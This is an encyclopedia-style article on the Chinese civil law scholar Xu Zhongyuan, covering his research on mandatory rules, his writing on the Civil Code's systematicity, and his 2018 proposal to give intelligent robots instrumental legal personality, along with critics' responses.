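# Xu Zhongyuan (许中缘): career, civil law scholarship and work on intelligent robots

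## Career and early work on mandatory rules

Xu Zhongyuan (许中缘) is a Chinese scholar of civil law, the field that covers property, contracts, family relations and compensation for harm between private parties. Xu is a professor at Central South University (CSU) in Changsha, Hunan province, and dean of its law school. Xu's early work was on mandatory rules, the parts of civil law that people cannot set aside by agreement. Later work covers the drafting of China's Civil Code and includes a 2018 proposal that intelligent robots, meaning machines or programs that act with some autonomy, should have legal personality as tools for human ends.

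*民法强行性规范研究* ("Research on Mandatory Rules in Civil Law"; Xu, 2009) lists Xu as an associate professor at the law school of Hunan University. By November 2018 Xu was a professor at CSU, a separate university in the same city. The author's note to Xu (2024), *民法教义学视角下功能主义释意的范式*, an article on how judges should interpret the Code, also gives the CSU post and mentions a doctorate in law. In May 2026 the English website of the CSU School of Law listed Xu as dean. The school was founded in May 2002, two years after three universities merged to form CSU, and has 59 full-time teachers, including 19 professors.

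The bylines and the school's page do not name the university that awarded Xu's doctorate or give the dates of the move to CSU and the start of the deanship. They also mention no office in a law society. The school lists honours held by its staff, including three places in national talent programmes and eleven provincial or ministerial titles, but it does not name the holders, so none can be credited to Xu on that evidence. In the 2024 article, Xu acknowledges funding from a National Social Science Fund project on an autonomous Chinese body of civil law knowledge and a Ministry of Education project on the national character of the Civil Code.

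### Civil subjects and the Civil Code

A civil subject (民事主体) is anyone or anything that can legally hold civil rights and owe civil duties, and legal personality is the status of being one. A car is not a civil subject. People can own it, sell it and pay for the damage it does, but it cannot own property itself.

Article 2 of the Civil Code recognises three kinds of civil subject. Natural persons are human beings, who under article 13 can hold civil rights from birth until death. Legal persons (法人) are organisations, such as companies and universities, that have their own property and act through human representatives. Unincorporated organisations, such as partnerships and sole proprietorships, are not legal persons but can sign contracts in their own names. To become a civil subject, an organisation needs a statute that provides for its type and usually has to register.

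Much of the practical difference between a limited company and an ordinary partnership is in who pays their debts. Suppose a limited company owes 5 million yuan and has 2 million. Its creditors share the 2 million, and shareholders who have paid in their capital normally owe nothing more. If the debtor is an ordinary partnership with the same accounts, the partners must pay the other 3 million themselves. Chinese lawyers use the term liability assets (责任财产) for the property from which a person's debts and damages can be paid. A partnership's creditors can claim beyond its own liability assets, against the partners, which a company's creditors normally cannot do against shareholders.

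These rules come near the beginning of the Civil Code. *《民法典》的制度传承、宏观模式与重要创新* by Zhang Pinghua (张平华, 2020) counts 1,260 articles in seven books: general provisions, property, contracts, personality rights, marriage and family, succession, and tort liability (compensation for wrongful harm). "Personality rights" here means rights such as those to one's name, reputation and privacy, not legal personality. The National People's Congress passed the General Provisions as a separate law in 2017 and adopted the whole Code on 28 May 2020. A Fudan University study pack issued six days later, the 党委教师工作部's *理论学习参考* (2020), gives 1 January 2021 as the date the Code would take effect. It also reprints the speech in which Wang Chen, a vice-chairman of the Congress's standing committee, presented the draft to the deputies and described codification as a major political and legislative task.

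### The 2009 article

China had no civil code when Xu wrote about mandatory rules, though efforts to draft one had begun decades earlier. Liang Huixing (梁慧星) recounts in *中国大陆制定民法典的几个问题* that political campaigns cut short the first two attempts after 1949, and that a third, begun in 1979, stopped in 1982 in favour of separate statutes. In 1998 a drafting group of nine agreed on a three-step plan: a unified contract law, then a property law within four or five years, then a code before 2010. The Contract Law came in 1999, but the Property Law took until 2007.

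Wang Liming (王利明, 2008), in *中国民事立法体系化之路径*, compared three forms for civil legislation: a code, separate statutes, and a compilation of those statutes. Wang argued that separate statutes would fragment the basic values of civil law and that a compilation would not make the rules consistent. By Wang's account, most scholars already favoured a code, though the other two camps had some influence. Xu's article, published on 15 April 2009, addressed the planned code months before its official target date.

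Much of contract law consists of default rules, which apply only where the parties have not agreed otherwise. If a contract does not specify where the buyer must pay, article 511 of the present Code requires payment at the location of the party receiving the money, but the parties can agree on another place. The parties cannot opt out of a mandatory rule (强行性规范). For example, under article 506 a clause that frees one party from liability for injuring the other is void even if both agreed to it.

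In *商事组织法中的强制性和任意性规范*, Guo Rui (郭锐) argues that legislators should look at a rule's effects and not its type, because extra default rules can become a means of infringing freedom. Guo rejects the assumption, found in praise for China's 2005 company law reform, that default rules serve freedom and mandatory rules restrict it, so a good reform cuts the number of mandatory rules. Default rules can, for example, let a majority vote away a small shareholder's protections.

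Article 506 is a mandatory rule within civil law itself. Many other mandatory rules come from public law, the law between the state and those it governs, where the usual sanctions are fines, licence withdrawals and prison. These rules affect private contracts indirectly. Suppose the legislature bans unlicensed banking for a public purpose, and two people make a contract that breaks the ban. The banking statute may provide for a fine without settling whether the contract is valid, and a court that enforced the contract would be helping the parties do what the state had forbidden. Civil law therefore contains a general provision that makes contracts void if they break mandatory provisions found elsewhere. This provision gives effect to many prohibitions that its drafters never listed, including some enacted later.

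The 2009 article is about this connection between public and private law. In the abstract, Xu says that mandatory rules play a large part in civil law but that scholars have not given them matching attention. Xu promises an account of the "internal and external nouns" of civil law. "Nouns" is presumably a slip for "norms", and the phrase seems to separate the rules inside civil law from those that enter it from outside. Xu also claims to offer some new theory about mandatory rules with a public-law character, and hopes the study will help both the drafters of a code and the courts.

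The abstract offers little argument, but drafters of a code would have reason to want such a theory. For each article, they have to decide whether the parties may depart from it, and word it so that a judge can tell. They also have to decide when a breach of public law invalidates a private contract. If every administrative prohibition could do so, parties could lose a contract to a regulation they had never heard of, but if none could, people could lawfully sue for the price of forbidden goods. Separate statutes can settle such questions piecemeal, whereas a code needs one answer in its general part that will govern everything from loans to leases.

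Xu also published a book under the same title, *民法強行性规范研究* (Xu 2010). According to its library record, Law Press in Beijing published it in September 2010, and it runs to 310 pages, including 18 of bibliography, compared with 12 for the article. The record has no table of contents, so it is unclear what the book adds to the article. Xu calls the article a "dissertation" in the 2009 English abstract, which might suggest that both texts grew out of a doctoral thesis. But Chinese journals often use that word for any academic paper, so the evidence is too thin to say.

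Xu remained interested in how state policy and private law interact. In the 2024 article, Xu argues that judges should use what Xu calls functional interpretation to bring policy and ordinary notions of reasonableness into their reading of the Code.

### Which breaches make a contract void

In April 2009, article 52(5) of the Contract Law voided any contract that broke a mandatory provision of a statute or administrative regulation, without exception. Zhu Qingyu (朱庆育, 2016), in *《合同法》第52条第5项评注*, traces how the Supreme People's Court narrowed this rule. The court first limited it to statutes of the national legislature and regulations of the State Council (the central government), which excluded local regulations and ministry rules. In a second interpretation, issued in the same month as Xu's article, the court further limited the rule to mandatory provisions "on validity". Guidance to judges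 then distinguished these from provisions that merely serve administration, whose breach need not make a contract void.

Zhu thinks this division caused confusion at every level, from the concepts to the decided cases. A judge can call a provision one "on validity" only after deciding that its breach should make the contract void, which is the question the label was meant to answer. Zhu proposes asking instead what the particular provision is for.

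Article 153(1) of the Civil Code keeps the general rule that an act is void if it breaks a mandatory provision of a statute or administrative regulation, but adds an exception for cases where that provision does not make the act void. Read alone, this is nearly circular, but it drops the two labels and directs the judge back to the provision that the parties broke. Crediting Xu with the clause would be an overstatement, because many scholars had worked on the problem.

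Two loans show how the exception works. In the first, a man without a banking licence makes a business of lending to the public, and he lends a shopkeeper 200,000 yuan at 15 per cent. Chinese banking law forbids such lending without approval in order to keep unsupervised lenders out of the market. Awarding him interest would reward the activity that the ban is meant to stop. The loan is therefore void, and the shopkeeper must return the 200,000 yuan, but the lender cannot claim the agreed interest.

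In the second case, a licensed bank with capital of 1 billion yuan lends 150 million to a factory. The Commercial Bank Law caps lending to any one borrower at a tenth of a bank's capital, so the loan is 50 million over the limit. This too breaches a national statute, and the wording is just as strict ("must not exceed"). But the cap exists to stop banks from risking too much on one customer, and the factory has no access to the bank's books and no duty to check them. If the loan were void, the factory would have to repay 150 million at once because of the bank's mistake. That could ruin the factory and cause the bank the loss the cap is meant to prevent. The regulator can fine the bank instead. The loan therefore stands under article 16 of the Supreme People's Court's 2023 interpretation of the contract rules, which allows a court to uphold a contract where penalties are enough to achieve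 the provision's purpose, the provision concerns one side's risk control, and the other side had no means or duty to check.

The Code itself sometimes sets a milder consequence. Under article 705, a lease may not run for more than twenty years, and if the parties sign for thirty, only the last ten are void.

How to reason about purposes in harder cases is still disputed. Zhang Cheng (章程, 2019) argues in *从基本权理论看法律行为之阻却生效要件* that traditional civil law doctrine cannot settle the matter alone, because it puts private autonomy first when the task is to weigh autonomy against other values. Zhang Cheng draws on constitutional law to separate mandatory rules that protect someone's basic rights from those that pursue a public interest, and applies a different method to each. The bank's lending cap would count as a public-interest rule. Proportionality, one of the tests Zhang Cheng uses, gives the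 same result as before, since a fine achieves the rule's purpose with less harm to the borrower.

Some evidence indicates that courts sort these cases more consistently than the theory would suggest. Xu Ke (许可, 2017), a different scholar with the same surname, studied Chinese judgments on employment contracts that broke mandatory provisions in *劳动合同的自治与规制*. He found that judges first selected public-law provisions directed at who may contract or what they may do, then excluded those that failed an analysis of purpose and interests. Employment law is unusually heavily regulated, so this pattern may not carry over to commercial loans.

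Some provisions worded with "must" or "must not" fall outside article 153(1). Yi Jun (易军, 2024), in *合同违法无效规则中行为规范与权限规范的区分*, distinguishes rules of conduct, which tell people what to do or avoid, from rules of authority, which determine who has the legal power to do something. Article 18 of the 2023 interpretation excludes rules of authority from article 153(1). If a company's representative signs a guarantee without the board resolution that company law requires, then on Yi's account the representative has acted without power, but nobody has violated a rule in the true sense. Whether the company is bound depends on the separate rules about representatives, chiefly on whether the other side acted in good faith.

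The rules on who can be a civil subject seem to work in much the same way. If two companies sign a contract that transfers a warehouse to a delivery robot, they commit no offence, but the transfer fails because a robot cannot own anything. Only legislation could change that, whatever the contract says.

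## Writing on the Civil Code

Xu's main article on the Civil Code came out in November 2018, when the Code was partly complete. In 2014 the Communist Party's Central Committee had called for a civil code, the first time a central Party document explicitly mentioned one. Huanqiu (2017), a news site, reported the official timetable in *民法总则草案今日亮相*. Drafting began in March 2015 under a group of five bodies, including the Supreme People's Court and the China Law Society. The National People's Congress was to pass a general part in March 2017. Its standing committee would review the remaining books in the first half of 2018, and the full Congress would adopt a single code in March 2020.

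The legislature largely kept to the plan. The Congress passed the General Provisions on time, and the standing committee gave the other books a first reading in August 2018. The Congress held the final vote two months late because the pandemic had delayed its annual session.

A general part holds rules that the later books share, such as article 148 of the Code, under which a person tricked into any kind of transaction can ask a court to cancel it. Passing this part first meant that drafters had to fit the later books to rules already in force. They also had to work with existing statutes. Xue Jun (薛军, 2015), a professor at Peking University, points out in *中国民法典编纂* that some of these dated from the planned economy and others from the market economy, and that they often conflicted. Xu asked what would hold such material together as a code.

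In *論民族主義與中國民法典* ("On Nationalism and the Chinese Civil Code", 2013), Xu noted how much nationalism had shaped the French and German codes, but thought that neither of two popular formulas, "Chinese characteristics" and "native resources", could guide a Chinese one, and that its drafters still had to find a compromise between nationalism and cosmopolitanism.

Another article, *論民法典與我國私法的發展*, evidently predates the General Provisions, since Xu proposes a layout for them. Xu wanted an open code with few definitions that recognised custom and legal theory as sources of law. Article 10 of the Code lets judges apply custom where no statute covers the matter, but does not mention legal theory. Political direction has no role in either abstract, though it comes first in the title of the 2018 article.

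### The 2018 argument

*政治性、民族性、体系性与中国民法典* ("Political Character, National Character, Systematicity and the Chinese Civil Code") appeared in the same year as Xu's article on robots. Xu's premise is that system is the life of a code. Systematicity (体系性) means that a code's parts share concepts and principles and do not contradict one another. Chinese scholars usually distinguish between an external and an internal system. Cui Jianyuan (崔建远, 2020), in *中国债法体系的解释论整合*, defines the external system as the logical arrangement of concepts and institutions, and the internal system as the basic values that justify the rules. For example, Article 148 is in the general part because it applies widely, which is an external reason, while the internal value behind it is free consent.

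Xu then argues that the code's political character is necessary to make it systematic. By passing the General Provisions, the state creates what Xu calls "systemic compulsion" (体系强制), which ties commercial law to civil law and the later books to the general part. Xu's reasoning is presumably that scholars can argue about a code's plan indefinitely, but a legislature settles much of it for later drafters by enacting the first part.

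Xu treats national character as the source of the code's content and as its distinguishing quality, and says that the essence of political character is to realise national character. In Xu's view, drafters have to build the national content systematically, and that content determines what form the system should take. Xu connects these ideas with the "four confidences", a Party slogan about confidence in China's path, theory, system and culture, and expects scholars to keep to the same direction in their work.

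Xu regards policy as the means of realising a political and national code, but also says that it breaks down the Code's systematic structure. Officials usually write a policy for one problem, and may change it when circumstances change, without checking what its terms mean in other statutes. Xu therefore argues that policy must follow the Code's internal and external systems. This is the article's most useful claim because it limits the role of politics by ruling out simply copying a policy into the Code. The 2009 article on mandatory rules dealt with a related problem, the effect of public law on private contracts.

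The argument from system to politics is weaker. A code needs political backing. Xue Jun cites Napoleon in France and Bismarck in Germany, and urged the Chinese drafters to finish while support lasted. But a government can back a code and leave its contents to jurists. Xie Hongfei (谢鸿飞), in *民法典的外部体系效益及其扩张*, values system as much as Xu does, arguing that it widens a code's reach and makes the law more stable. Yet Xie concludes that the Code should stay as purely private as possible and that drafters should remove its public-law clauses.

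"National character" also needs a fuller definition. Philip Huang (黄宗智, 2017), in *中国正义体系的三大传统与当前的民法典编纂*, finds three traditions in Chinese justice: the old tradition, which includes community mediation, written law imported from the West, and the legacy of the revolution. He criticizes the drafters for focusing mainly on the imported law. A code could carry out every current policy and still neglect mediation, which Huang considers a large part of how Chinese justice works.

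### A land policy becomes law

Farmland policy illustrates the work involved in fitting a policy to the system. Village collectives own most farmland, and member households hold long-term rights to farm particular plots. From 2013 the government promoted "three rights separation" (三权分置), which would let larger farms work the land without the households losing their rights. It would add a third right, the "land management right" (土地经营权), for whoever farmed the plot. Liu Xudong and He Dong (劉旭東、何東, 2018), in *析論中國農村土地「三權分置」下的經營權*, trace the official use of this term to a central policy document of January 2014.

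A policy document could leave the nature of the new right vague, but courts would need to know whether it was a property right, which binds everyone, or a contractual right, which normally binds only the other party. Liu and He thought it could not be a property right, because only statute can create property rights and, in their view, existing property law had no sound way to derive a second right of use from the household's. The alternative was a lease, which they considered too weak to achieve the policy's aims. In *农地三权分置视野下土地承包权的重构*, Gao Shengping (高圣平, 2017) tried to translate the policy into legal terms and found, for instance, that the "land contract right" of the policy documents was the household's existing right under another name.

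The legislature put the management right into the rural land statute in December 2018, weeks after Xu's article, and later into the Code's book on property. Under article 341, the holder of a management right lasting five years or more can register it, but cannot assert an unregistered right against a third party in good faith. For example, a household might grant a ten-year right to one farming company and then grant a right over the same plot to another. The first company keeps the land if it has registered its right, but otherwise cannot assert that right against a second company that did not know of the earlier grant.

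In a later article, *农村土地承包法修改后的承包地法权配置*, Gao classes the management right as contractual, with effects similar to those of a property right once the holder registers it. So the policy did have to take legal form, as Xu says it must, but the system also accommodated the policy, since the property book now contains a right that Gao does not consider a property right.

### How much system a code needs

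Xue Jun rejects the premise that system is the life of a code. He traces two ideas of a code to the sixth-century Roman emperor Justinian. Justinian's officials compiled the Codex from imperial decrees and the Digest from jurists' writings so that practitioners could find the law in force, and they ordered the material only loosely. The Institutes was a short textbook with the force of law, arranged strictly under persons, things and actions. The makers of Europe's great civil codes mostly followed the Institutes, partly because they hoped citizens would read the codes. Xue Jun thinks that hope has failed, because people without legal training may understand the words of an article and still not know how a court will apply it.

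He therefore wanted China to compile and restate its existing law, removing contradictions and filling gaps. Judges and lawyers could keep the framework they knew, and because they had learned the system in their training, a less systematic text would do little harm in court. He thought recent codes were moving this way. The Dutch code of 1992 has a whole book on transport, and in 2002 Germany added consumer rules to its code even though they disturbed its uniform treatment of persons.

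Xue Jun also advised completing the whole code at once. He warned that if the legislature redesigned the law and released it book by book, the relation between new and old rules would become extremely complicated. The legislature chose two steps anyway, so from October 2017 until the end of 2020 courts had to apply the new General Provisions alongside the General Principles of 1986, which covered much of the same ground.

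Xue Jun and Xu disagree less than their slogans suggest. Xue Jun also wants rules that are logically tight and consistent in their values, and removing a contradiction between two statutes requires deciding which value should prevail. They differ over the purpose of making the code systematic. Xue Jun wants it to be only as systematic as is useful to the courts, while Xu also expects the system to give form to the nation's character.

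### The dispute over the finished Code

After 2020, the debate turned to whether the Code had succeeded as a system. Su Yongqin (苏永钦), a professor at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, called it a quasi-code. Xu Guodong (徐国栋), a Roman law specialist at Xiamen University, replied in 2021 in an article that also summarises Su's criticism. Hisazumi Yazawa translated the article into Japanese as *中国民法典による新法学提要体系の採用とその理由について*.

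Su mainly objects that the Code has no general part on obligations, the duties one person owes another because of a contract, an accident or some other event. Suppose a lorry driver knocks down a farmer's wall and owes 20,000 yuan, and the farmer wants to transfer the claim to a builder. The German code puts the rule on transfer among its general rules on obligations. The Chinese rule is in the book on contracts, although the driver and the farmer have no contract. A judge applies it through article 468, which extends the general contract rules to other obligations unless their nature prevents it. Su considers this a step back from the German and Swiss codes of more than a century ago, and thinks replacing nine statutes with the Code was wasted effort.

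Xu Guodong answers that Su recognises only one kind of system, in which drafters extract shared rules and place them above the particular ones. He argues that arranging books side by side also creates a system, because their order shows readers what civil law contains and what it values. He also thinks nearly all the general rules on obligations are really contract rules. A Nazi-era German draft code dropped the general part, several Japanese scholars questioned theirs during a reform that began in 2009, and Laos adopted a code without one in 2018. His suggestion that Germany kept its general part because the victorious Allies imposed it is hard to believe, since German legislators kept it when they overhauled the law of obligations in 2002.

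Xu concedes that he failed in one aim, which was to have the books on persons and the family come before property. The Code puts property and contracts first.

The gap Su identifies is real, because the drafters would hardly have needed article 468 if contracts and other obligations had nothing in common. But the article also fills much of that gap, and Cui Jianyuan argues that interpreters can organise the Code's rules on obligations along German lines without new legislation. Bu Yuanshi (卜元石, 2023), a professor at Freiburg, reports in *德国学者眼中的中国《民法典》* that German scholars rank the Code with the world's other civil codes, though the unclear links between its provisions have confused them. Yazawa describes the main task as joining the old statutes together, with new rules added in places, which is close to what Xue Jun had asked for.

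All this tends to weaken Xu Zhongyuan's claim that politics is the way to make a code systematic. Political direction did produce a code, nearly on schedule, after earlier attempts had failed. But if it had also made the code systematic, specialists would probably have fewer doubts. The claim that national content affects a code's form is better supported. The Code's separate book on personality rights departs from the German plan, and Xu Guodong welcomes the Code as the work of a country relying mainly on its own scholarship. Even so, he describes its structure as a new version of Justinian's Institutes.

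### Work after the Code

After the Code took effect, Xu Zhongyuan wrote about how judges should interpret it. In the 2024 article on functional interpretation, Xu argues that the Code's text is only part of the legal order, which also includes the effects of applying a rule, value judgments, and informal norms such as policy. Xu calls functional interpretation a revolution in legal method and claims that it makes judges' choice of a rule's purpose more objective, which would help answer the familiar objection that judges can choose whichever purpose suits them.

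Article 9, the "green principle", is a likely place to try this. It requires people to conduct civil activities in ways that help save resources and protect the environment, and Zhang Pinghua counts it among the policies that the Code turned into law. Xiao Feng (肖峰, 2022), in *论民法绿色原则的规范结构及其授权本质*, argues that it allows a judge to give an extra claim or defence to the party who saves resources, and denies that it brings restrictive environmental duties into civil law. On this reading, a seller whose customer wants a whole heating system replaced over a small fault might have an additional argument for repairing the fault instead.

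Other scholars want firmer limits. Wang Liming and Zhang Hao (王利明 and 章豪, 2025), reviewing the previous year's research in *在守正创新中构建中国自主的民法学知识体系*, mention a proposal that courts should apply a proportionality test before restricting private rights on environmental grounds, and that people whose lawful interests give way should receive compensation. Functional interpretation would need such limits because judges would fit policy into the Code case by case and could give the same policy different weight, whereas a legislature does it once for everyone. Xu's 2018 warning that policy dissolves the law's systematic structure seems to apply here too.

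Xu's other 2024 article, *建构中国民法学自主知识体系的本体论*, returns to national character. In 2013 Xu had doubted that "Chinese characteristics" could guide a code. In this article, Xu wants Chinese civil law scholarship to have its own theory and vocabulary, based on the Code. The theme was common by then. Wang and Zhang present the whole field's work in 2024 as progress towards an "autonomous knowledge system", and quote Xi Jinping's call for civil law theory with distinctively Chinese characteristics.

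Xu denies that shared Roman terms make Chinese law a copy of foreign law, comparing them to Chinese clothes and language, which don't change a foreigner's appearance. This comparison understates the role of legal terms. In the farmland dispute, Chinese lawyers had to use the imported distinction between property and contractual rights to work out whether a farming company could keep its land.

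## The 2018 proposal to give robots legal personality as tools

In *论智能机器人的工具性人格* ("On the Instrumental Personality of Intelligent Robots"), published in the journal *法学评论* in 2018, Xu argued that the law should make intelligent robots civil subjects so that they can serve people better. The proposal also relies on an imported model, the legal person, which the German Civil Code recognised more than a century ago.

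### How robots became a question for civil lawyers

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider several ways of dealing with the damage robots cause. One option, which the essay *Tool or Colleague* quotes, was "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". The most advanced robots would become "electronic persons" and be liable for the damage they caused. Other options, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, did not require a new kind of legal person.

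Chinese scholars sometimes overstated how firm the European position was. Shi Guanbin (石冠彬, 2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, reports that the Parliament's legal affairs committee had called for the new status. The Commission never proposed it, and in October 2020 the Parliament recommended that any reform start from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality.

Saudi Arabia made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen on 25 October 2017. A month later, China Daily (2017) cited Sophia and the European plan in an article on the legal problems of AI. The first problem it raised was whether AI could be a civil subject. Sophia was poor evidence for either side because, as Shi notes, the development team had planned the robot's clever answers in advance.

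According to Shi, Chinese publications on AI and law multiplied from 2017. Sun Zhanli (孙占利, 2018) counted ten positions on robots' legal personality in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, published a few months before Xu's article.

Xu's next article on the subject, *论智能汽车侵权责任立法* (2019), on smart cars, gives some idea of the research behind this work. Its note credits three projects without naming their leaders. The first, a National Social Science Fund project, was on the use of AI in judging, and its number indicates a 2018 grant. The second, a Ministry of Education project, was on new forms of civil liability in the age of AI. The third was on the interaction between court decisions and public policy, which is close to Xu's older interest in how policy enters private law.

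### Personality without moral status

As Shi summarises it, Xu's argument starts from companies and other legal persons. The German Civil Code lets an association hold rights and owe debts in its own name, although nobody supposes that an association has a conscience or dignity. It has this capacity because it helps people pursue their purposes. Xu thinks the law recognises civil subjects according to what serves human interests. On that view, robots could have legal personality for the same reason companies do, without having any more moral standing than companies.

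Instrumental personality would depend on its usefulness to people, unlike the personality of a human, who is a civil subject from birth whether or not anyone benefits. Shareholders do not wrong a company by winding it up when they no longer need it, and Xu's reasoning suggests that an owner could similarly scrap a robot once its debts were settled.

Companies have no feelings or moral worth, so the comparison with them answers the objection that robots lack both. It does not show that robots ought to be civil subjects. Cranes are useful too, but nobody would gain from letting them own property. Xu needs to identify some benefit that people cannot get while robots remain property. Feng Jue (馮珏), a critic of the smart-car proposal, complains that the debate stopped at the comparison without a full case for such a benefit.

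The most likely benefit of legal personality concerns compensation. Suppose a courier company's delivery robot injures a cyclist. While the robot is property, the cyclist can claim from the courier company or, if the robot was defective, from the manufacturer. If the robot were a civil subject, the cyclist could claim from the robot, but the claim would be worthless unless somebody had given the robot assets to cover its liability. Xu later proposed a fund for smart cars.

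Shi counts Xu among the scholars who would give robots only a limited personality, but the summary does not list the rights and duties that would come with it. A legislature would have to settle many details, as Shi's own scheme shows. Shi's 2018 article on copyright in robots' works proposed compulsory insurance to fund a robot's liability. Under the more detailed scheme in the 2019 article, the robot would be a civil subject but remain its owner's property. The owner would hold whatever the robot earned, but those earnings would be available to compensate anyone the robot injured.

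Suppose a robot has insurance cover of 500,000 yuan, has earned 80,000 yuan from its paintings, and causes 550,000 yuan of damage. The insurer pays 500,000 and the other 50,000 comes out of the robot's earnings. The owner must then insure the robot again before it does anything else with legal effect. If insurers refuse, the robot has to stop, and an owner who lets it carry on is jointly liable for everything that follows.

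Shi sees no theoretical obstacle to such a scheme, but no urgent need for it. Courts could treat a picture made by a robot as the work of the person using it, and product liability or special insurance could cover accidents involving self-driving cars. Xu's argument is more vulnerable to this objection than most, because if legal personality is only a means, it has to work better than the alternatives.

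### Rival answers

Many Chinese scholars would keep treating robots as things in law. Zheng Ge argued in 2017 that humans end up paying however a robot is held liable, which, in Sun's account of the argument, makes a robot's legal personality superfluous. Humans also bear a company's losses in the end, but the company's legal personality still matters because it determines which of them pay and how much. Zheng's objection therefore works only if the existing rules already divide the losses from robots acceptably.

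Yang and Fanaei (2023), in *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law*, reach the same result by comparing robots with humans. They say a natural person needs a human body and brain, an independent will and the ability to play a social role. They argue that robots remain things because they have no human cells, and that manufacturers should pay under product liability law. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks robots are like people, but Xu's proposal does not depend on that claim, since companies have legal personality without having brains. Yang and Fanaei add that robots do not fit the present definition of a legal person either, but Xu was asking for the law to change.

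The 2017 article by Yuan Zeng, which Xu's smart-car article cites, is closer to Xu's position. In Sun's summary, Yuan argues that AI qualifies for rights and duties because it can act independently. Yuan also argues that its personality must be limited because it can bear the consequences of its acts only to a limited extent, and that it needs special liability rules, compulsory insurance and supervision centred on human interests. Much of this is compatible with Xu's view, but Yuan starts from what the machine can do, while Xu starts from what people need. Only Yuan's reasoning would therefore favour giving personality to a highly autonomous robot if doing so brought people no benefit.

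Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei proposed an idea similar to Xu's in a 2017 conference paper, which Sun also describes. They wanted to use a legal fiction to give AI a "second-class" personality for the sake of human interests, with a register modelled on the one for legal persons. They thought that calling the personality "limited" missed the main point, that humans had made the machine. Xu, whose article came later, seems to have added the name and a sharper separation between legal personality and moral status.

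Under Wu Handong's control test, robots controlled by people or companies do not yet qualify as subjects, from which Sun infers that a robot outside their control might. This is almost the reverse of Xu's position, since a robot outside human control is no longer a dependable tool. Sun expects lawyers to adopt the tool view, the control view and legal fictions in turn as machines develop. But he requires a robot to have its own awareness and be able to express its intentions before it can have personality, although companies have these abilities only through the people who run them.

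*论机器人的法律人格* (2018) gives a more cautious answer. It treats AI as a thing in principle but would use a legal fiction to make it a legal subject in particular situations. This fits Xu's premise rather well, because lawyers could ask in each situation whether personality was useful.

In a two-tier version of the "electronic person", the robot is a civil subject, and the people or companies responsible for it are indirectly liable, up to a limit, for the damage it causes. Supporters think this would help with contracts as well as accidents. For example, a care robot might notice that household supplies are low and order expensive ones that the patient does not want. They argue that the patient has to pay if the robot is property, but can reject an order that exceeded the robot's authority if it is the patient's agent.

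But article 171 of the Civil Code then allows a seller who acted in good faith to claim from the agent, so the robot would need assets to cover this liability too. Legislators can also handle automatic orders without creating a new legal subject. Sun cites a 1999 American uniform law that calls a program acting without human review an "electronic agent" but does not count it as a person.

### Companies and chimpanzees

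Feng Jie (冯洁, 2019; not the Feng Jue mentioned earlier) criticizes the comparison with companies itself in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*. The paper does not cite Xu's article, but its argument is directly relevant to it.

In Feng Jie's theory, a civil subject must have a will capable of exercising rights and obeying duties, and the legislature must have good reason to grant it that status. Slaves had such a will, but legislators refused them the status. A company has no will of its own, but the law attributes its directors' acts to it, so its rights and debts can be traced to the humans who run and own it.

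A robot has no members, and no director makes its decisions. Feng Jie concludes that the law can attribute a robot's acts to people but cannot attribute people's acts to the robot. The point about members is too strong, since a charitable foundation is a legal person under article 92 of the Civil Code and consists of donated property. Xu's comparison is weakest on decision-making, because a foundation still needs people to decide for it, whereas an intelligent robot is appealing because it decides much for itself.

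Feng Jie thinks robots are closer to animals. A chimpanzee learns that it can eat a banana its keeper offers if it gets a pat on the head for doing so, and learns not to take another chimpanzee's banana if the keeper hits it for that. It learns the consequences of each act without understanding that stealing is wrong. A robot likewise adjusts to permission and punishment. On this view, even a program that matches new cases to old judgments cannot understand why like cases should be treated alike.

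That last example is out of date, because current language models can explain at length why like cases deserve like treatment. People still disagree about whether the models understand duties or only reproduce what others have written about them. The law also doesn't require everyone to understand duties. A newborn baby understands less about them than Feng Jie's chimpanzee does, yet Shi points out that legal systems treat people without legal capacity as civil subjects.

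Feng Jie also rejects the idea that "limited" personality is a compromise, because whether something is a civil subject is a yes-or-no question that comes before how many rights it has. Xu's term does not avoid this objection, because a robot with instrumental personality would still be a civil subject.

The objection about money is harder for Xu to meet. Owners, manufacturers and users could pay for the damage, in which case the robot is their tool. They could set up a fund, but then the fund would be the legal person. They could buy compulsory insurance, but car owners do this without the car becoming a civil subject. Feng Jie imagines a pet owner who sets some money aside as the pet's "independent property" and tells a bitten passer-by that no more is available. Robot personality could give owners the same excuse for not paying more.

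Shareholders already have a limit of this kind, and Feng Jie accepts it because it serves human needs. Feng Jie also concedes that society might tolerate a capped fund to help the robot industry grow. The injured cyclist could then receive the same sum under either approach. The remaining disagreement would be over whether the robot or the fund is the civil subject. Choosing the fund is simpler because Chinese law already has legal persons of that kind.

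### Proposals since generative AI

The arrival of generative AI brought new versions of these arguments. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* (2024) uses reasoning close to Xu's. It argues that AI should be a legal subject by fiction, within a human-centred legal order, and regards this as the only workable solution. It also calls for rules on how an AI subject begins and ends, who supervises it, what property it has and how it pays for damage, which are much the same questions a company statute has to settle.

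*确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024) would treat AI as a person of limited capacity, like a child of ten, with a guardian. The guardian would be the human decision-maker that Feng Jie could not find behind a robot. Under article 1188 of the Civil Code, damages come first from the ward's property, and the guardian makes up the shortfall. If the delivery robot had 20,000 yuan, its guardian would owe the cyclist the other 40,000. The cyclist would be better protected than under a capped fund, but the owner, as guardian, would pay much as before, as Zheng Ge predicted.

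Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (李凌、白硕扬、熊思琪, 2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, think both sides have spent too long weighing usefulness against the state of the technology. They go back to what philosophers have meant by "subject" and "person", and conclude that generative AI can be neither a subject nor a bearer of human dignity. Xu did not claim in 2018 that machines have dignity, so the dispute is over whether legal personality can be separated from it. The example of companies suggests that it can. Separating the two may be harder for a machine that talks, because users could easily take its legal status as confirmation that it is conscious.

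Xu is not known to have published a reply to Feng Jie or these later writers, or to have commented on generative AI or on AI agents that shop and sign contracts for their users. The 2019 article refers readers to the 2018 one for the reasons robots need instrumental personality, and applies the idea to smart cars.

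## Self-driving cars: the 2019 liability proposal and its critics

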